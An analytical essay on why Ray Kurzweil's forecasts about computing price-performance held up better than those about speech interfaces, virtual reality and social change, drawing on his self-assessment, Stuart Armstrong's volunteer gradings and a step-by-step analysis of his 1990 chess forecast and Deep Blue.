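# Why Ray Kurzweil's hardware forecasts did better than his forecasts about interfaces and society

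## The forecasts and the method behind them

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and writer who has been publishing forecasts with specific dates since 1990, about computers and what people would do with them. His forecasts about the cost, speed and size of computers mostly came true or came close. His forecasts about talking to computers, virtual reality, nanotechnology and changed habits did much worse. Many of these came true late, and some still haven't come true. He often made both kinds of forecast in the same chapter and from the same theory, so comparing them can show how widely that theory applies.

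Kurzweil came to forecasting through his inventions. According to the author's note in his *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, he led the teams that built a machine that reads print aloud, the first text scanner that could read any typeface, and the first commercial large-vocabulary speech-recognition system. Such products take years to develop, and the computers they run on change in the meantime. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, even when engineers can make them work. So he began collecting figures on processors, memory and communications to design for the computers that would exist when he finished.

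Kurzweil had waited for hardware himself, in his work on speech recognition. In 1982 he founded a company to make a word processor that takes dictation, which needed a great deal of computer speed and memory. Kurzweil (1999) reported that personal computers became fast enough for continuous speech in the late 1990s, and that he then dictated the rest of the book he was writing at around a hundred words a minute. That experience may have led him to treat computing power as the thing to wait for.

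### Three books

Three books contain most of the dated forecasts. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) covers the 1990s and the early decades of the twenty-first century, often with loose dates, and predicts that a computer will become world chess champion. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has chapters set in 2009, 2019 and 2029, written in the present tense. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 forecasts for 2009 alone, under headings that include the computer itself, education, warfare, the arts and philosophy. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has a page of forecasts for about 2010 and then jumps to 2030. It also has dozens of growth curves, which Kurzweil regards as forecasts too because each implies that the trend will continue.

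Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. A singularitarian is someone who understands this idea and has thought about what it means for their own life. Most of his forecasts that have already come due are about much more ordinary things, such as what a $1,000 computer can do and whether people type.

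### The law of accelerating returns

The core of Kurzweil's theory, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that “fundamental measures of information technology follow predictable ...”. He means capacity (how much a memory chip stores, for example) and price-performance (how much computation a fixed sum of money buys, usually given in calculations per second per dollar). He holds that the curve for computing continued undisturbed through two world wars and the Great Depression.

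A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is therefore constant. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads on a lake. If the pads cover 1/128 of the water, which is less than 1 percent, and double every three days, they will cover half the lake after eighteen days and all of it three days later.

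To forecast the day on which the lake closes, its owner needs one line of arithmetic:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target level ÷ present level)

Here that gives 3 × log₂(128) = 3 × 7 = 21 days. An error about the doubling time matters much more than an error about the present level. If the pads cover half the area he thinks they do, he is wrong by three days, but if the doubling time is six days instead of three, he is wrong by three weeks. A forecaster with a long and steady series can therefore be quite careless about the present level and still get the year nearly right, provided that the series continues.

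Kurzweil expects the growth in computing to continue because engineers use each generation of technology to make the next. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he pointed out that people designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas designers now use workstations that work out many of the details. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he also argued that as computing becomes more cost-effective, companies put more resources into improving it, which increases the growth rate itself. He put the doubling time of computer speed per dollar at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he was writing.

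No single technique can sustain this growth indefinitely. Shrinking the transistors on a chip works until they are a few atoms wide, and then the gains flatten out, so the technique's progress follows an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil argues that this flattening creates pressure to find a replacement, which then starts its own S-curve. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in this way, and integrated circuits replaced single transistors. Moore's law, the observation that engineers fit about twice as many components on a chip every two years, describes only the fifth technique in his series. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and the larger trend to continue.

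Kurzweil also limited the law to information technologies. Some critics had pointed out that razors went from one blade to two to four, and asked where the eight-blade razor was. Kurzweil replied that shavers are “not (yet)” an information technology. The “yet” is partly serious, because he thinks other technologies can become information technologies. In his view, medicine did so once biologists had collected the genome and could treat it as software. This makes it rather hard to say in advance what the law excludes.

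The other limit he concedes is that the law does not predict which project, company or technical standard will prevail. This matters little for a forecast about calculations per dollar, since any manufacturer's chip will do. It matters more for other forecasts, such as the one that people will dictate their letters. That forecast names no company, but some dictation product still has to win against the keyboard, and the law cannot predict whether one will.

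### From a curve to a date

Many of Kurzweil's forecasts are threshold forecasts, in which he predicts that something will pass a stated level by a stated date. The clearest example is his forecast of when a $1,000 computer will match the human brain, whose capacity he estimates at 20 million billion calculations per second. In the 1999 book, he predicted that such a computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009 and match the brain around 2020. That is a 20,000-fold increase, or a little over fourteen doublings, in about eleven years, which implies a doubling roughly every nine months. This is faster than the yearly doubling he gave in 2001, as it should be if the growth rate is itself rising.

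So far this is trend extrapolation, which continues a measured series into the future. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a friendly 1999 article, described Kurzweil as working out what is likely to happen alongside the growth in microchip power. This next step takes more than extrapolation, because the curve projects only the power. Estimating what people will be able to do with it, and whether they will want to, requires separate evidence.

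Kurzweil sometimes gave separate dates for hardware and software. For human-level intelligence, he expected sufficient hardware in a supercomputer by the end of the 2000s and in a machine the size of a personal computer by the end of the 2010s, with the software following by the mid-2020s. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both, by the end of the 2020s. Many of his forecasts about everyday life give only the finished result and its year.

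### Five kinds of forecast

The forecasts are grouped here by subject, and the groups do not follow Kurzweil's own headings. Quotations use the wording he reprinted in 2010.

| Kind | Example | Published, and for when |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance and size | “A $1,000 personal computer can perform about a trillion calculations per second.” | 1999, for 2009 |
| Devices | “Individuals primarily use portable computers.” | 1999, for 2009 |
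| Interfaces (speech and virtual reality) | “The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition” | 1999, for 2009 |
| Physical technologies | Autonomous nanoengineered machines “have been demonstrated and include their own computational controls” | 1999, for 2009 |
| Social change that needs adoption | “the need for cities will diminish” | 1990, no fixed date |

Someone with a price list and a benchmark could quickly settle the forecast about the $1,000 computer, though people might disagree about which calculations count. Checking the forecast about portable computers requires a survey, because "primarily" refers to what users do. Kurzweil was more careful about nanoengineered machines, which engineers construct atom by atom, than his reputation would suggest. He added that in 2009 people would not yet consider nanoengineering practical.

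In his forecast about cities, Kurzweil started from the idea that they grew up around ports and factories and later became places where people gathered to communicate. If people could meet and share information from anywhere, he argued, they would have less reason to gather. Even if he was right about the technology, the forecast would still depend on what millions of households and employers decided to do.

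Some forecasts are about both hardware and interfaces. "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" is literally about devices, but a reader in 1999 would probably have taken it to mean that people had found something better than typing. A music player without a keyboard counts in the forecast's favour only on the literal reading.

### Capability and diffusion

The dictation forecast contains two claims. Kurzweil wrote that speech recognition would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists, and that people would use it for the majority of text. The first claim is about capability, which is what a technology can do, however few people use it. The second is about diffusion, or adoption, which is the spread of a technology through a population over time. One good machine in a laboratory is enough to establish a capability, but the diffusion claim required a very large number of people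 to stop typing.

When Kurzweil defends his record, he distinguishes between predicting that a technology will exist and predicting that it will be common. In the 1999 book he wrote only that eyeglass displays that project images onto the retina “are also used”, so in his view a few products in military service and on sale in Japan were enough to make the forecast correct. He concedes that the wording of a similar forecast in the 2005 book leaves it unclear whether the displays merely had to exist or had to be common. His defence is fair where the original wording supports it, but a reader learns very little about how people will live from a forecast that a handful of military headsets can fulfil.

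Kurzweil did take diffusion into account. In the 1990 book he expected a personal computer good enough for a child's schoolwork around the end of the century, then added ten years because schools had taken about that long to adopt earlier computer technology. He defines mass adoption as use by a quarter of the population in advanced countries, and observes that the World Wide Web reached that level within a decade of its invention. For the internet, he could extrapolate from the number of connected machines, which was doubling every year in the mid-1980s from a base of tens of thousands and so pointed to tens of millions ten years later. That is close to a trend line for diffusion itself, and he had nothing comparable for the share of text that people dictate.

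### Candidate explanations for the gap

The simplest candidate explanation for the difference is that Kurzweil had a long data series to extrapolate for hardware, but not for interfaces or society. He could plot computer speed per dollar for 49 machines across the whole twentieth century and extend the line. Where no such series existed, he had to guess at a date, perhaps by asking when the hardware would be good enough.

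Another possible explanation is that software lagged behind hardware. A forecast is hardware-limited if the last requirement to be met is enough computing power, and software-limited if it is a working method. Engineers can have faster chips and still not know how to make a computer understand a sentence. Kurzweil replies to this objection, which he calls the criticism from software, in a section of *The Singularity Is Near*.

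Some forecasts may instead have failed because too few people were willing to use the technology. Adoption may follow laws quite unlike those of chip performance, partly because it has a ceiling. A technology used by 1 percent of the population reaches 64 percent after six doublings and cannot double again. Adoption also depends on habit, regulation, the difficulty of switching, and whether the old way was good enough. Kurzweil responds to this explanation too in his 2005 book, under the heading “The Unbearable Slowness of Social Institutions”. The software and adoption explanations are both consistent with people still typing in 2009, but they can be distinguished by checking how accurate dictation was by then. If it was accurate and people typed anyway, the obstacle was adoption; otherwise, the software method was still missing.

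The remaining possible explanation is that the forecasts themselves differed in vagueness and difficulty. A forecast of a trillion calculations per second is precise, but the strength of other claims can vary between texts. The 1999 book describes virtual reality in 2009 as “still at an early stage”, while in *Accelerating Intelligence* Kurzweil predicts that by then computers will have disappeared and displays in glasses and contact lenses will provide full visual immersion. It is also surely easier to predict that a century-old trend will last another ten years than that most people will give up a habit in the same time. If these differences explain most of the gap between his hardware forecasts and the others, a similar gap should appear in the records of other forecasters, including those who never relied on exponential trends.

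## What the gradings show when forecasts are sorted by kind

Kurzweil and two rounds of volunteers have each graded a long list of forecasts from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil put his success rate for 2009 at 86 percent, and the volunteers put it at less than half that. Neither Kurzweil nor the volunteers set out to compare hardware with interfaces or social change, so the overall percentages can't show whether the hardware forecasts did better. Sorting the individual verdicts by kind of forecast gives a better idea, although the result depends quite heavily on who did the grading.

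### The three gradings

In his 2010 self-assessment, Kurzweil judged 115 of his 147 forecasts for 2009 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The figure of 86 percent combines the first two groups. He called a forecast "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within the next year or two, which he thinks is close enough because the book gave its dates by decade. His example is a film of his in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He would then lose his bet with Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur who doubts that a computer will pass by 2029, but he thinks his picture of the future would still be essentially correct. That standard is fair when the alternative view is that something will take centuries, but it is less helpful to an inventor timing a product.

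Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, was dissatisfied with the existing ratings and recruited volunteers for a new one. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013), he split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They rated statements true or weakly true in 42 percent of their 531 assessments and false or weakly false in 46 percent. For a second group, from Youtopia, a website that awards points for volunteering, the figures were 30 percent and 57 percent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record.

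Armstrong published his grading instructions in a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*. Volunteers were to read words like “many” and “routinely” as someone in 1999 would have understood them, give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous, and not mark a statement down for being obvious. They also had to count a statement as true if it came true by 2011, two years after Kurzweil's date. Kurzweil allows himself roughly the same delay when he calls a forecast “essentially correct”, so short delays can't explain much of the difference between 86 percent and 42 percent. Most of it must come from how the graders divided up the forecasts, how they read the wording, and what they believed about the technology of the time.

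The difference between the two groups of volunteers is harder to interpret. Both groups were small, and the Youtopia group gave most statements only one rating. Its members also chose which statements to rate, whereas the first group rated them in random order. Armstrong omitted a rule against letting neighbouring statements affect a verdict from the Youtopia group's instructions, which may have lowered some scores. It seems safest to treat 30 and 42 percent as rough estimates of the same thing.

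In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. His 34 assessors, 24 of whom rated every statement, made 3,078 assessments. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12 percent of these rated the statement true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent “cannot decide”, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. About a quarter were favourable, compared with 42 percent for the ten-year forecasts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the assessors had to judge the world as it was in 2019, without the two extra years that the ten-year forecasts had. They also couldn't give credit for the sudden spread of remote teaching during the pandemic.

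### Sorting Kurzweil's own verdicts

Kurzweil arranged his self-assessment by chapter, and the chapter totals don't show the gap between his hardware forecasts and those about interfaces and society. The first four chapters contain 77 of the 147 forecasts. In them, he rates 22 of 26 forecasts about the computer itself as correct or essentially correct, along with 17 of 21 about education, 9 of 10 about disabilities and 19 of 20 about communication, which puts computers third. But each chapter mixes several kinds of forecast. The computer chapter, for example, covers both processor speeds and dictation.

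The table below sorts that chapter's 26 forecasts into kinds similar to those in the previous section. The verdicts are Kurzweil's, but he did not sort the forecasts.

| Kind | Forecasts | Correct | Essentially correct | Partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, size and circuits | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Devices, networks and stored data | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Interfaces (speech, sound, virtual reality) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
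| Physical technologies (nanomachines) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Research under way | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The four partially correct forecasts are about dictation, conversational interfaces with animated characters, tiny speakers that place sound anywhere in a room, and nanomachines. Some of the sorting is debatable. Computers without keyboards and computers that recognise their owners' faces could both count as interfaces, which would raise the number of correct interface forecasts from two of five to four of seven. The speakers could count as devices, which would put one failure in the device row. The pattern survives either change, but with so few forecasts, a few more changes like these would obscure it.

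Speech accounts for most of the gap. Eight forecasts in the four chapters require a computer to recognise what someone is saying: two about dictation, two about translation, and one each about conversational interfaces, students talking to their computers, live captions for deaf people, and a talking guide for blind people. Kurzweil marks two of the eight correct, one essentially correct, four partially correct and one wrong. Of the other 69 forecasts, he marks 58 correct, 6 essentially correct and 5 partially correct. By his own marking, then, five of the eight speech forecasts fell short, compared with five of the other 69. This is good evidence because Kurzweil had worked on speech recognition for decades and had no obvious reason to mark it harshly.

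Virtual reality looks quite different in the self-assessment, where Kurzweil marks nearly everything about it correct. He had predicted that by 2009 virtual environments where people meet "with full visual realism" would have replaced online chat rooms. As evidence, he cites video calls, expensive conference rooms and Second Life, an online world in which users control animated figures. But video calls are not virtual environments, and Second Life lacks full visual realism. A stricter grader would probably have marked this forecast wrong. The two interface forecasts marked correct in the table also involve virtual reality.

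Kurzweil's gradings show little sign of a gap for social change either. He gives most of the education forecasts full marks, but many are loosely worded, such as the forecast that computers would play a central role in all facets of education. The business chapter has two clearer failures. Kurzweil expected the greatest gains to continue to be in the stock market, and he expected economists to decide that falling prices were a good thing. He marks both forecasts partially correct and maintains that the economists are mistaken about falling prices.

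### The statements about 2019

The 2020 grading is a better test of the gap, because many people rated the same statements and Kurzweil wasn't one of them. Armstrong's follow-up post, *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, lists each statement's mean score, from 1 for true to 5 for false, and its standard deviation, which measures how much the assessors disagreed. Only three of the 105 statements had a mean that rounds to 1, and 32 had a mean of at least 4.5.

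The table shows the five statements that every assessor called false, the two with the best scores, and the two that assessors disagreed about most.

| Statement about 2019, in paraphrase | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls routinely include 3D images from displays worn on the eyes | Virtual reality | False, unanimously |
| People can mistake a projected person for one who is physically present | Virtual reality | False, unanimously |
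| A fully convincing artificial sense of touch is widely available | Virtual reality | False, unanimously |
| Such technology is popular for medical examinations and sex | Virtual reality, adoption | False, unanimously |
| People often prefer it even when a human partner is nearby | Virtual reality, adoption | False, unanimously |
| There is still a human underclass | Social | Mean 1.3 |
| People use strong encryption, yet privacy remains a major issue | Social | Mean 1.4 |
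| A student without a computer rarely has a problem, because computing is everywhere | Social, devices | Standard deviation 1.7 |
| Electronic memory has fully replaced spinning disks | Hardware | Standard deviation 1.6 |

All five unanimous failures are about virtual reality, which supports the claim that Kurzweil's interface forecasts did badly and makes his own generous marks for 2009 look doubtful. But the two best scores belong to forecasts about society. Both predict that an existing problem will continue, which doesn't require anyone to buy anything or change a habit. Armstrong thought the one about privacy was a real achievement for 1999, since it also said that databases would record nearly everything people did. The explanations in the previous section are about adoption forecasts, and a forecast about society doesn't have to be one.

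The statement about spinning disks shows that a forecast isn't safe just because it is about hardware. Solid-state memory had become much cheaper, as an extrapolator would expect, and many new laptops had no disk. But disks had also become cheaper, and companies still bought them to store large amounts of data. Armstrong considered the statement false and suspected that the word "fully" had caused the disagreement. These nine statements were chosen because they are at the extremes, so they can't show how well the average hardware or interface forecast did.

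One commenter looked for groupings in the full set of scores with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns, or components, that account for the most variation in a set of numbers. The first four components explained 14, 11, 9 and 8 percent of the variation, so no single pattern dominated. The commenter saw no clear clusters but thought some of the smaller components might correspond to batches of related statements, such as those about virtual reality.

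This is weaker evidence against the gap than it might seem. The average standard deviation was 0.97, compared with 1.4 for scores spread evenly over the scale, so the assessors agreed fairly well about which statements were false. An analysis of how true each statement was should therefore have found one large component running from true to false. The commenter's analysis didn't find one, so it probably measured how the assessors differed from one another, which has little to do with whether statements about virtual reality scored worse than statements about hardware.

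### The opposite reading

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and essayist, has argued for almost the reverse of the pattern described so far. In a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, he recalled grading Kurzweil's forecasts for 2010 and thinking that they overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, while the software forecasts were generally much better. He thought this was even more true of the forecasts for 2019. His example of a complete miss was carbon nanotube computer chips, which in 2020 were “not even on the horizon”. He listed speech recognition, live captions in glasses and translation apps for ordinary conversation as forecasts that he said had come true in the previous few years. He also credited Kurzweil with predicting the wide use of neural networks, which he thought most people in 1999 would have dismissed.

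Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of "hardware". Engineers can raise calculations per dollar without nanotubes, so a price-performance forecast can come true while a forecast about materials fails. This fits the exception Kurzweil makes for technical standards. Branwen is right that some of the hardware forecasts did badly. Kurzweil did well at predicting how much computing people could buy, and less well at predicting what the machines would contain.

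The rest of the disagreement is about dates and use. Branwen was looking at what software could do around 2019. Kurzweil forecast that people would dictate most text by 2009, so software that worked ten years later doesn't make his forecast correct.

Branwen's argument counts against the idea that Kurzweil succeeded only where he had a long data series. Branwen doubts that anyone in 1999 could have predicted the later progress in speech and translation by extrapolating from the statistical methods then in use, yet Kurzweil predicted it. He may have been lucky, or he may have been right that enough computing power would eventually make better methods practical. If he was right, the hardware trend helped predict progress in software, though it was a poor guide to the year.

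### How a lenient reading turns a miss into a hit

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked by a personal network. To check this, he imagines someone at a desk who might have a phone, a camera, an iPod or a wireless headset in their pockets, and a computer, a printer and some communication devices on the desk. That is well short of a dozen by an ordinary count. He points out that many of these devices contain more than one computer, which brings the total "close to a dozen", and that multi-core processors will soon take it past twelve. He marks the forecast essentially correct, so it counts towards the 86 percent.

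Each step makes the forecast easier to satisfy. A printer on a desk is only loosely "around" someone's body, and few people carried all those gadgets in 2009. The count also depends on treating parts of a machine as separate computers. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that a processor with several cores isn't more than one computer, and wasn't in 1990 either. A reader in 1999 would surely have imagined a dozen distinct devices. Armstrong's instructions told volunteers to use that reader's understanding, so the forecast would probably have failed under them.

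The same commenter noticed that Kurzweil also shifts the meanings of "common" and "typical". The commenter calls something "common" if it isn't surprising to see it, and "typical" if it would be surprising not to. Kurzweil seems to use "typical" for things that aren't surprising to see, and "common" for things that are on sale, however few people have them. For example, he had predicted that people would commonly use translating telephones for many pairs of languages, and he marked this essentially correct because of phone apps that had mostly appeared in the second half of 2009. He was stricter with his forecast about captions for deaf people, which he marked only partially correct because they didn't yet commonly use the technology.

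IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that most of the forecasts have so many loopholes that they are nearly unfalsifiable, and that the clearest successes are often unoriginal. The first claim is too strong. Volunteers in both gradings chose "cannot decide" only about a tenth of the time, so they usually felt able to reach a verdict. But the criticism about loopholes does apply to many of the successes in the self-assessment, where Kurzweil himself decided what the words meant.

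A forecast with a precise number can still be graded generously. Kurzweil predicted that people would combine idle computers over the internet to match his figure for the human brain, 20 million billion calculations per second. He marks this correct, citing a project that ran at 3.9 million billion, less than a fifth of that. Readers can dispute this grade by comparing the two figures, but a forecast that relies on a word like “commonly” has no agreed figure to check.

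Lenient grading therefore affects the sorted table as well as the total. The row for devices contains several of the most generous verdicts, including those on the forecasts of a dozen computers and of personal computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", for which Kurzweil's evidence includes a jacket with many pockets for gadgets. A stricter grader would probably find a smaller gap between devices and speech, because the devices would do worse. Stricter grading would have less effect on the forecast about the price of a trillion calculations per second.

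The graders might also have disagreed about the facts. Another commenter pointed out that volunteers may not know how far new technology has spread, while Kurzweil may overestimate it. The commenter suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and seeing how many changed their verdicts. A photograph should persuade a volunteer who had never heard of head-mounted displays for soldiers, but not one who thought the forecast meant something other than use by a few military units.

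### Counting one success several times

The score also depends on how graders divide the forecasts. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second part, which predicted little change, true. Splitting the sentence gave Kurzweil one success out of two. Combining statements can lower the score. A reader who checked some of Armstrong's own verdicts required every part of a forecast to be basically right, and found a success rate of 10 to 20 percent where Armstrong had found more than 50 percent.

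The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, raised a related problem: he thought that many of Kurzweil's forecasts were far from independent. Someone who expects Moore's law to continue can make one forecast about it, or separate forecasts about laptops, supercomputers and the speed of particular programs. In the extreme case, they could forecast computer performance for each of a thousand consecutive minutes, and nearly all of those forecasts would succeed or fail together. Shulman didn't think that Kurzweil's forecasts were that closely linked. For example, the speed of a single processor stopped keeping pace with the total power of supercomputers, so a forecast about one could succeed while a forecast about the other failed.

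This applies to failures too. The five speech forecasts that fell short in the self-assessment mostly depended on speech recognition becoming good enough and popular enough by 2009. Two of them make almost the same claim about dictation, but Kurzweil marks one partially correct and the other wrong. Three of the five unanimous failures for 2019 were also likely to fail together, because nobody could prefer an artificial sense of touch to the real thing unless it was convincing.

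Counting each underlying development once would leave perhaps a handful of successes, such as cheaper computation and wireless networks, and a handful of failures, such as speech recognition, virtual reality and nanomachines. The gap would remain, but it would be based on only a few technologies, so a percentage calculated from dozens of forecasts makes it look more certain than it is. Each failure also needs its own explanation, since speech recognition and nanomachines could easily have been late for different reasons.

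### Ten years late, or twice as slow

A more charitable view is that Kurzweil was right about what would happen and wrong only about when. Some readers of the 2020 results suggested that his forecasts for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. This could mean that his forecasts are all about ten years early, or that everything takes about twice as long as he expects. For forecasts that he made in 1999, the two versions are:

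constant delay: actual year = forecast year + 10

double time: actual year = 1999 + 2 × (forecast year − 1999)

Kurzweil's forecasts might come true ten years late, or they might take twice as long as he predicted. For a forecast made in 1999 about 2009, both versions give 2019, so the ten-year forecasts don't show which is right. For a forecast about 2019, the first gives 2029 and the second gives 2039. One commenter put the probability of the first version at about 15 percent and of the second at about 25 percent, and so thought it more likely that neither was right. Armstrong also doubted that there was a consistent delay. He expected some forecasts to be right, some premature and some wrong.

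One test is to grade the 2019 statements again in 2029 and 2039. Volunteers could already regrade the 172 statements about 2009, using Armstrong's original instructions but comparing the statements with the world of 2019. The people who said that those forecasts had mostly come true cited a forum discussion, which is much weaker evidence than a second grading.

A higher score wouldn't be enough to confirm either version. As Armstrong noted, many of the forecasts stay true once they have come true, so the score should rise over time even if the delays are irregular. A better test would record the year each forecast came true, if it did, and compare the delays for different kinds of forecast. If Kurzweil's only mistake was a uniform delay, his forecasts about computing power should be as late as those about speech. His own marks already count against this, since he gives the $1,000 computer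 full credit for 2009 but doesn't expect dictation to produce most text for perhaps another ten years.

Kurzweil's 1990 book is a further check because its forecasts started from an earlier date. There he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. One did in 1997, and neither version of the delay can explain that early result.

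## The 1990 chess forecast, step by step

Kurzweil's best-known successful forecast is that a computer would beat the world chess champion, which happened in 1997. It is easier to work through than most of his other forecasts because chess ratings already measured the gap between the best machine and the best human.

That number is the Elo rating, which goes up when a player scores better than expected against rated opponents and down when the player scores worse. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 percent, with a draw counting as half a win. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), an average club player is rated around 1500 and national-level players are above 2000. Garry Kasparov, the world champion in 1990, was rated about 2800.

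### How a computer chooses a move

The chess programs of the time used minimax search, which the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and stops at some fixed depth. It scores each position at that depth, for example by adding up the values of the pieces, and works backwards. It takes the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's, because a good opponent will choose the most damaging reply.

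Suppose the program has two possible moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. After A, one reply leaves the program nine points ahead and the other leaves it five points behind. After B, the replies leave it level or one point ahead. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0. The program therefore plays B, even though A could lead to the best result.

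In *A Formula for Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) reduced the method to one rule: choose your best move on the assumption that your opponent will do the same. A computer that followed every line to the end of the game would play perfectly, but he calculated that its first move would take about 40 billion years. A practical program has to stop early, and it generally plays better the further ahead it looks.

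Looking further ahead takes much more computation. Chess programmers measure depth in half-moves, or plies, each of which is one move by one player. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so a program that examined all of them would do 30 to 40 times as much work for each extra half-move. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces this work. In the example, a program that has already scored B as 0 can abandon A as soon as it finds the reply worth −5, because A can then be worth no more than −5. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that with good move ordering the multiplier falls to roughly its square root, or about six.

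Other estimates are close to this. Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chips for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), he wrote that four more half-moves multiply the number of positions by about a thousand. That works out to a multiplier of about 5.6 per half-move, compared with the eight Kurzweil used.

### Why exponential hardware gave a straight line

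The wait for one more half-move follows from the multiplier and the doubling time of the hardware:

years per half-move = doubling time × log₂(multiplier)

If each extra half-move requires six times as much computing power, looking one half-move further ahead takes log₂(6), or about 2.6, doublings. That is 3.9 years if computing power doubles every 18 months, and 5.2 years if it doubles every 24. The next half-move requires another sixfold increase and takes just as long, so the program's look-ahead grows by one half-move every four or five years even though the hardware improves exponentially.

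Ken Thompson, who developed the chess machine Belle at Bell Laboratories, measured the value of a half-move by playing Belle against itself at different depths. Regan reports that each extra half-move added about 200 rating points. A gain of 200 points every 3.9 to 5.2 years is between 39 and 52 points a year. In his 1992 column, Kurzweil wrote that computers had been gaining a “remarkably consistent 45 points each year”. His own multiplier of eight takes three doublings, or four and a half years at 18 months each, which gives 44 points a year.

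This agreement gave a reason, beyond the ratings themselves, to expect the line to continue. Kurzweil could see that faster hardware allowed deeper search and that deeper search raised a program's rating. But in a follow-up experiment, Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon had already found that the rating gain from each extra half-move shrank beyond a depth of seven.

Later data show a similar pattern over a longer period. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which covers chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, and a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. That figure probably overstates the effect of hardware, because programmers were also improving their methods during those years, and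 the two effects are hard to separate using a correlation.

Parallel processing changed the calculation because a team that could afford many chips could divide the search among them and avoid some of the wait for faster ones. A hundredfold increase in speed equals about 6.6 doublings, or 10 to 13 years of ordinary progress. Chess suits this approach reasonably well because different chips can examine different branches, although coordinating them wastes some of the gain.

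### The book's date and the later one

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil (1990) predicted that a computer would be world chess champion “by the year 2000”. The more precise date of 1998 comes from a later account, *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), in which he recalled working out how far ahead a champion has to look and comparing this with the speed of special-purpose computers. He called the 1998 date “overly conservative by one year”. The computer won in 1997, about three years before the book's deadline.

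Ratings give the same year by a different route. Kurzweil (2024), in *The virtual book revisited*, a column that first appeared in February 1993, said that in 1990 the leading machine, HiTech, had a rating of 2400 and the human champion 2800. A newer machine had since reached 2600. The sum is the gap divided by the yearly gain:

(2800 − 2400) ÷ 45 = 8.9 years

The lines cross in late 1998, counting from the start of 1990. The table shows how that date changes with a different starting machine, and with the slower average gain measured for 1957 to 2019.

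| Starting point | Gap to 2800 | At 45 points a year | At 37.6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 at the start of 1990 | 400 | Late 1998 | Mid-2000 |
| 2600 at the start of 1990 | 200 | Mid-1994 | Spring 1995 |
| 2600 in September 1992 | 200 | Early 1997 | End of 1997 |

A 200-point change in the starting machine's rating moves the forecast date by more than four years. Each rating point corresponds to a fixed percentage increase in computing power, and the Deep Blue team planned on 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed. In the lily-pad example, an error about the present level made little difference because the owner was wrong by at most a factor of two. A 200-point error in the starting machine's rating is like being wrong about the size of the lily patch by a factor of ten.

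Kurzweil did start from the wrong machine, HiTech, which had passed 2400 in 1988. That same year, Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament game. Regan gives its rating as 2552. Adding 45 points a year to that rating would have put the crossing around 1994, when no computer was ready to beat Kasparov in a match at normal speed.

Kurzweil also overestimated how fast chess machines would improve in the years leading up to 1997. Even if Deep Blue deserved a rating of 2850 that year, the best machine's rating had risen only about 35 points a year since Deep Thought's breakthrough. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, rated Deep Blue at just over 2700, which would make the gain nearer 20 points a year. Kurzweil started from too low a rating and expected too fast a rise, and the two errors nearly cancelled. He deserves credit for getting the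 decade right, but coming within a year of the event was partly luck.

### Deep Blue

Kasparov first played a match against Deep Blue in February 1996. He lost the opening game but won the match 4–2. In the rematch in May 1997, Deep Blue won 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

The 1997 machine combined an IBM supercomputer of 30 processors with 480 chips designed only for chess. In a search twelve half-moves deep, one processor handled the first four half-moves, all 30 shared the next four, and the chess chips handled the last four. Along forcing lines, such as a series of checks and captures, the search reached up to about 40 half-moves. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so the whole machine could in theory examine about a billion, but in practice it sustained 200 million.

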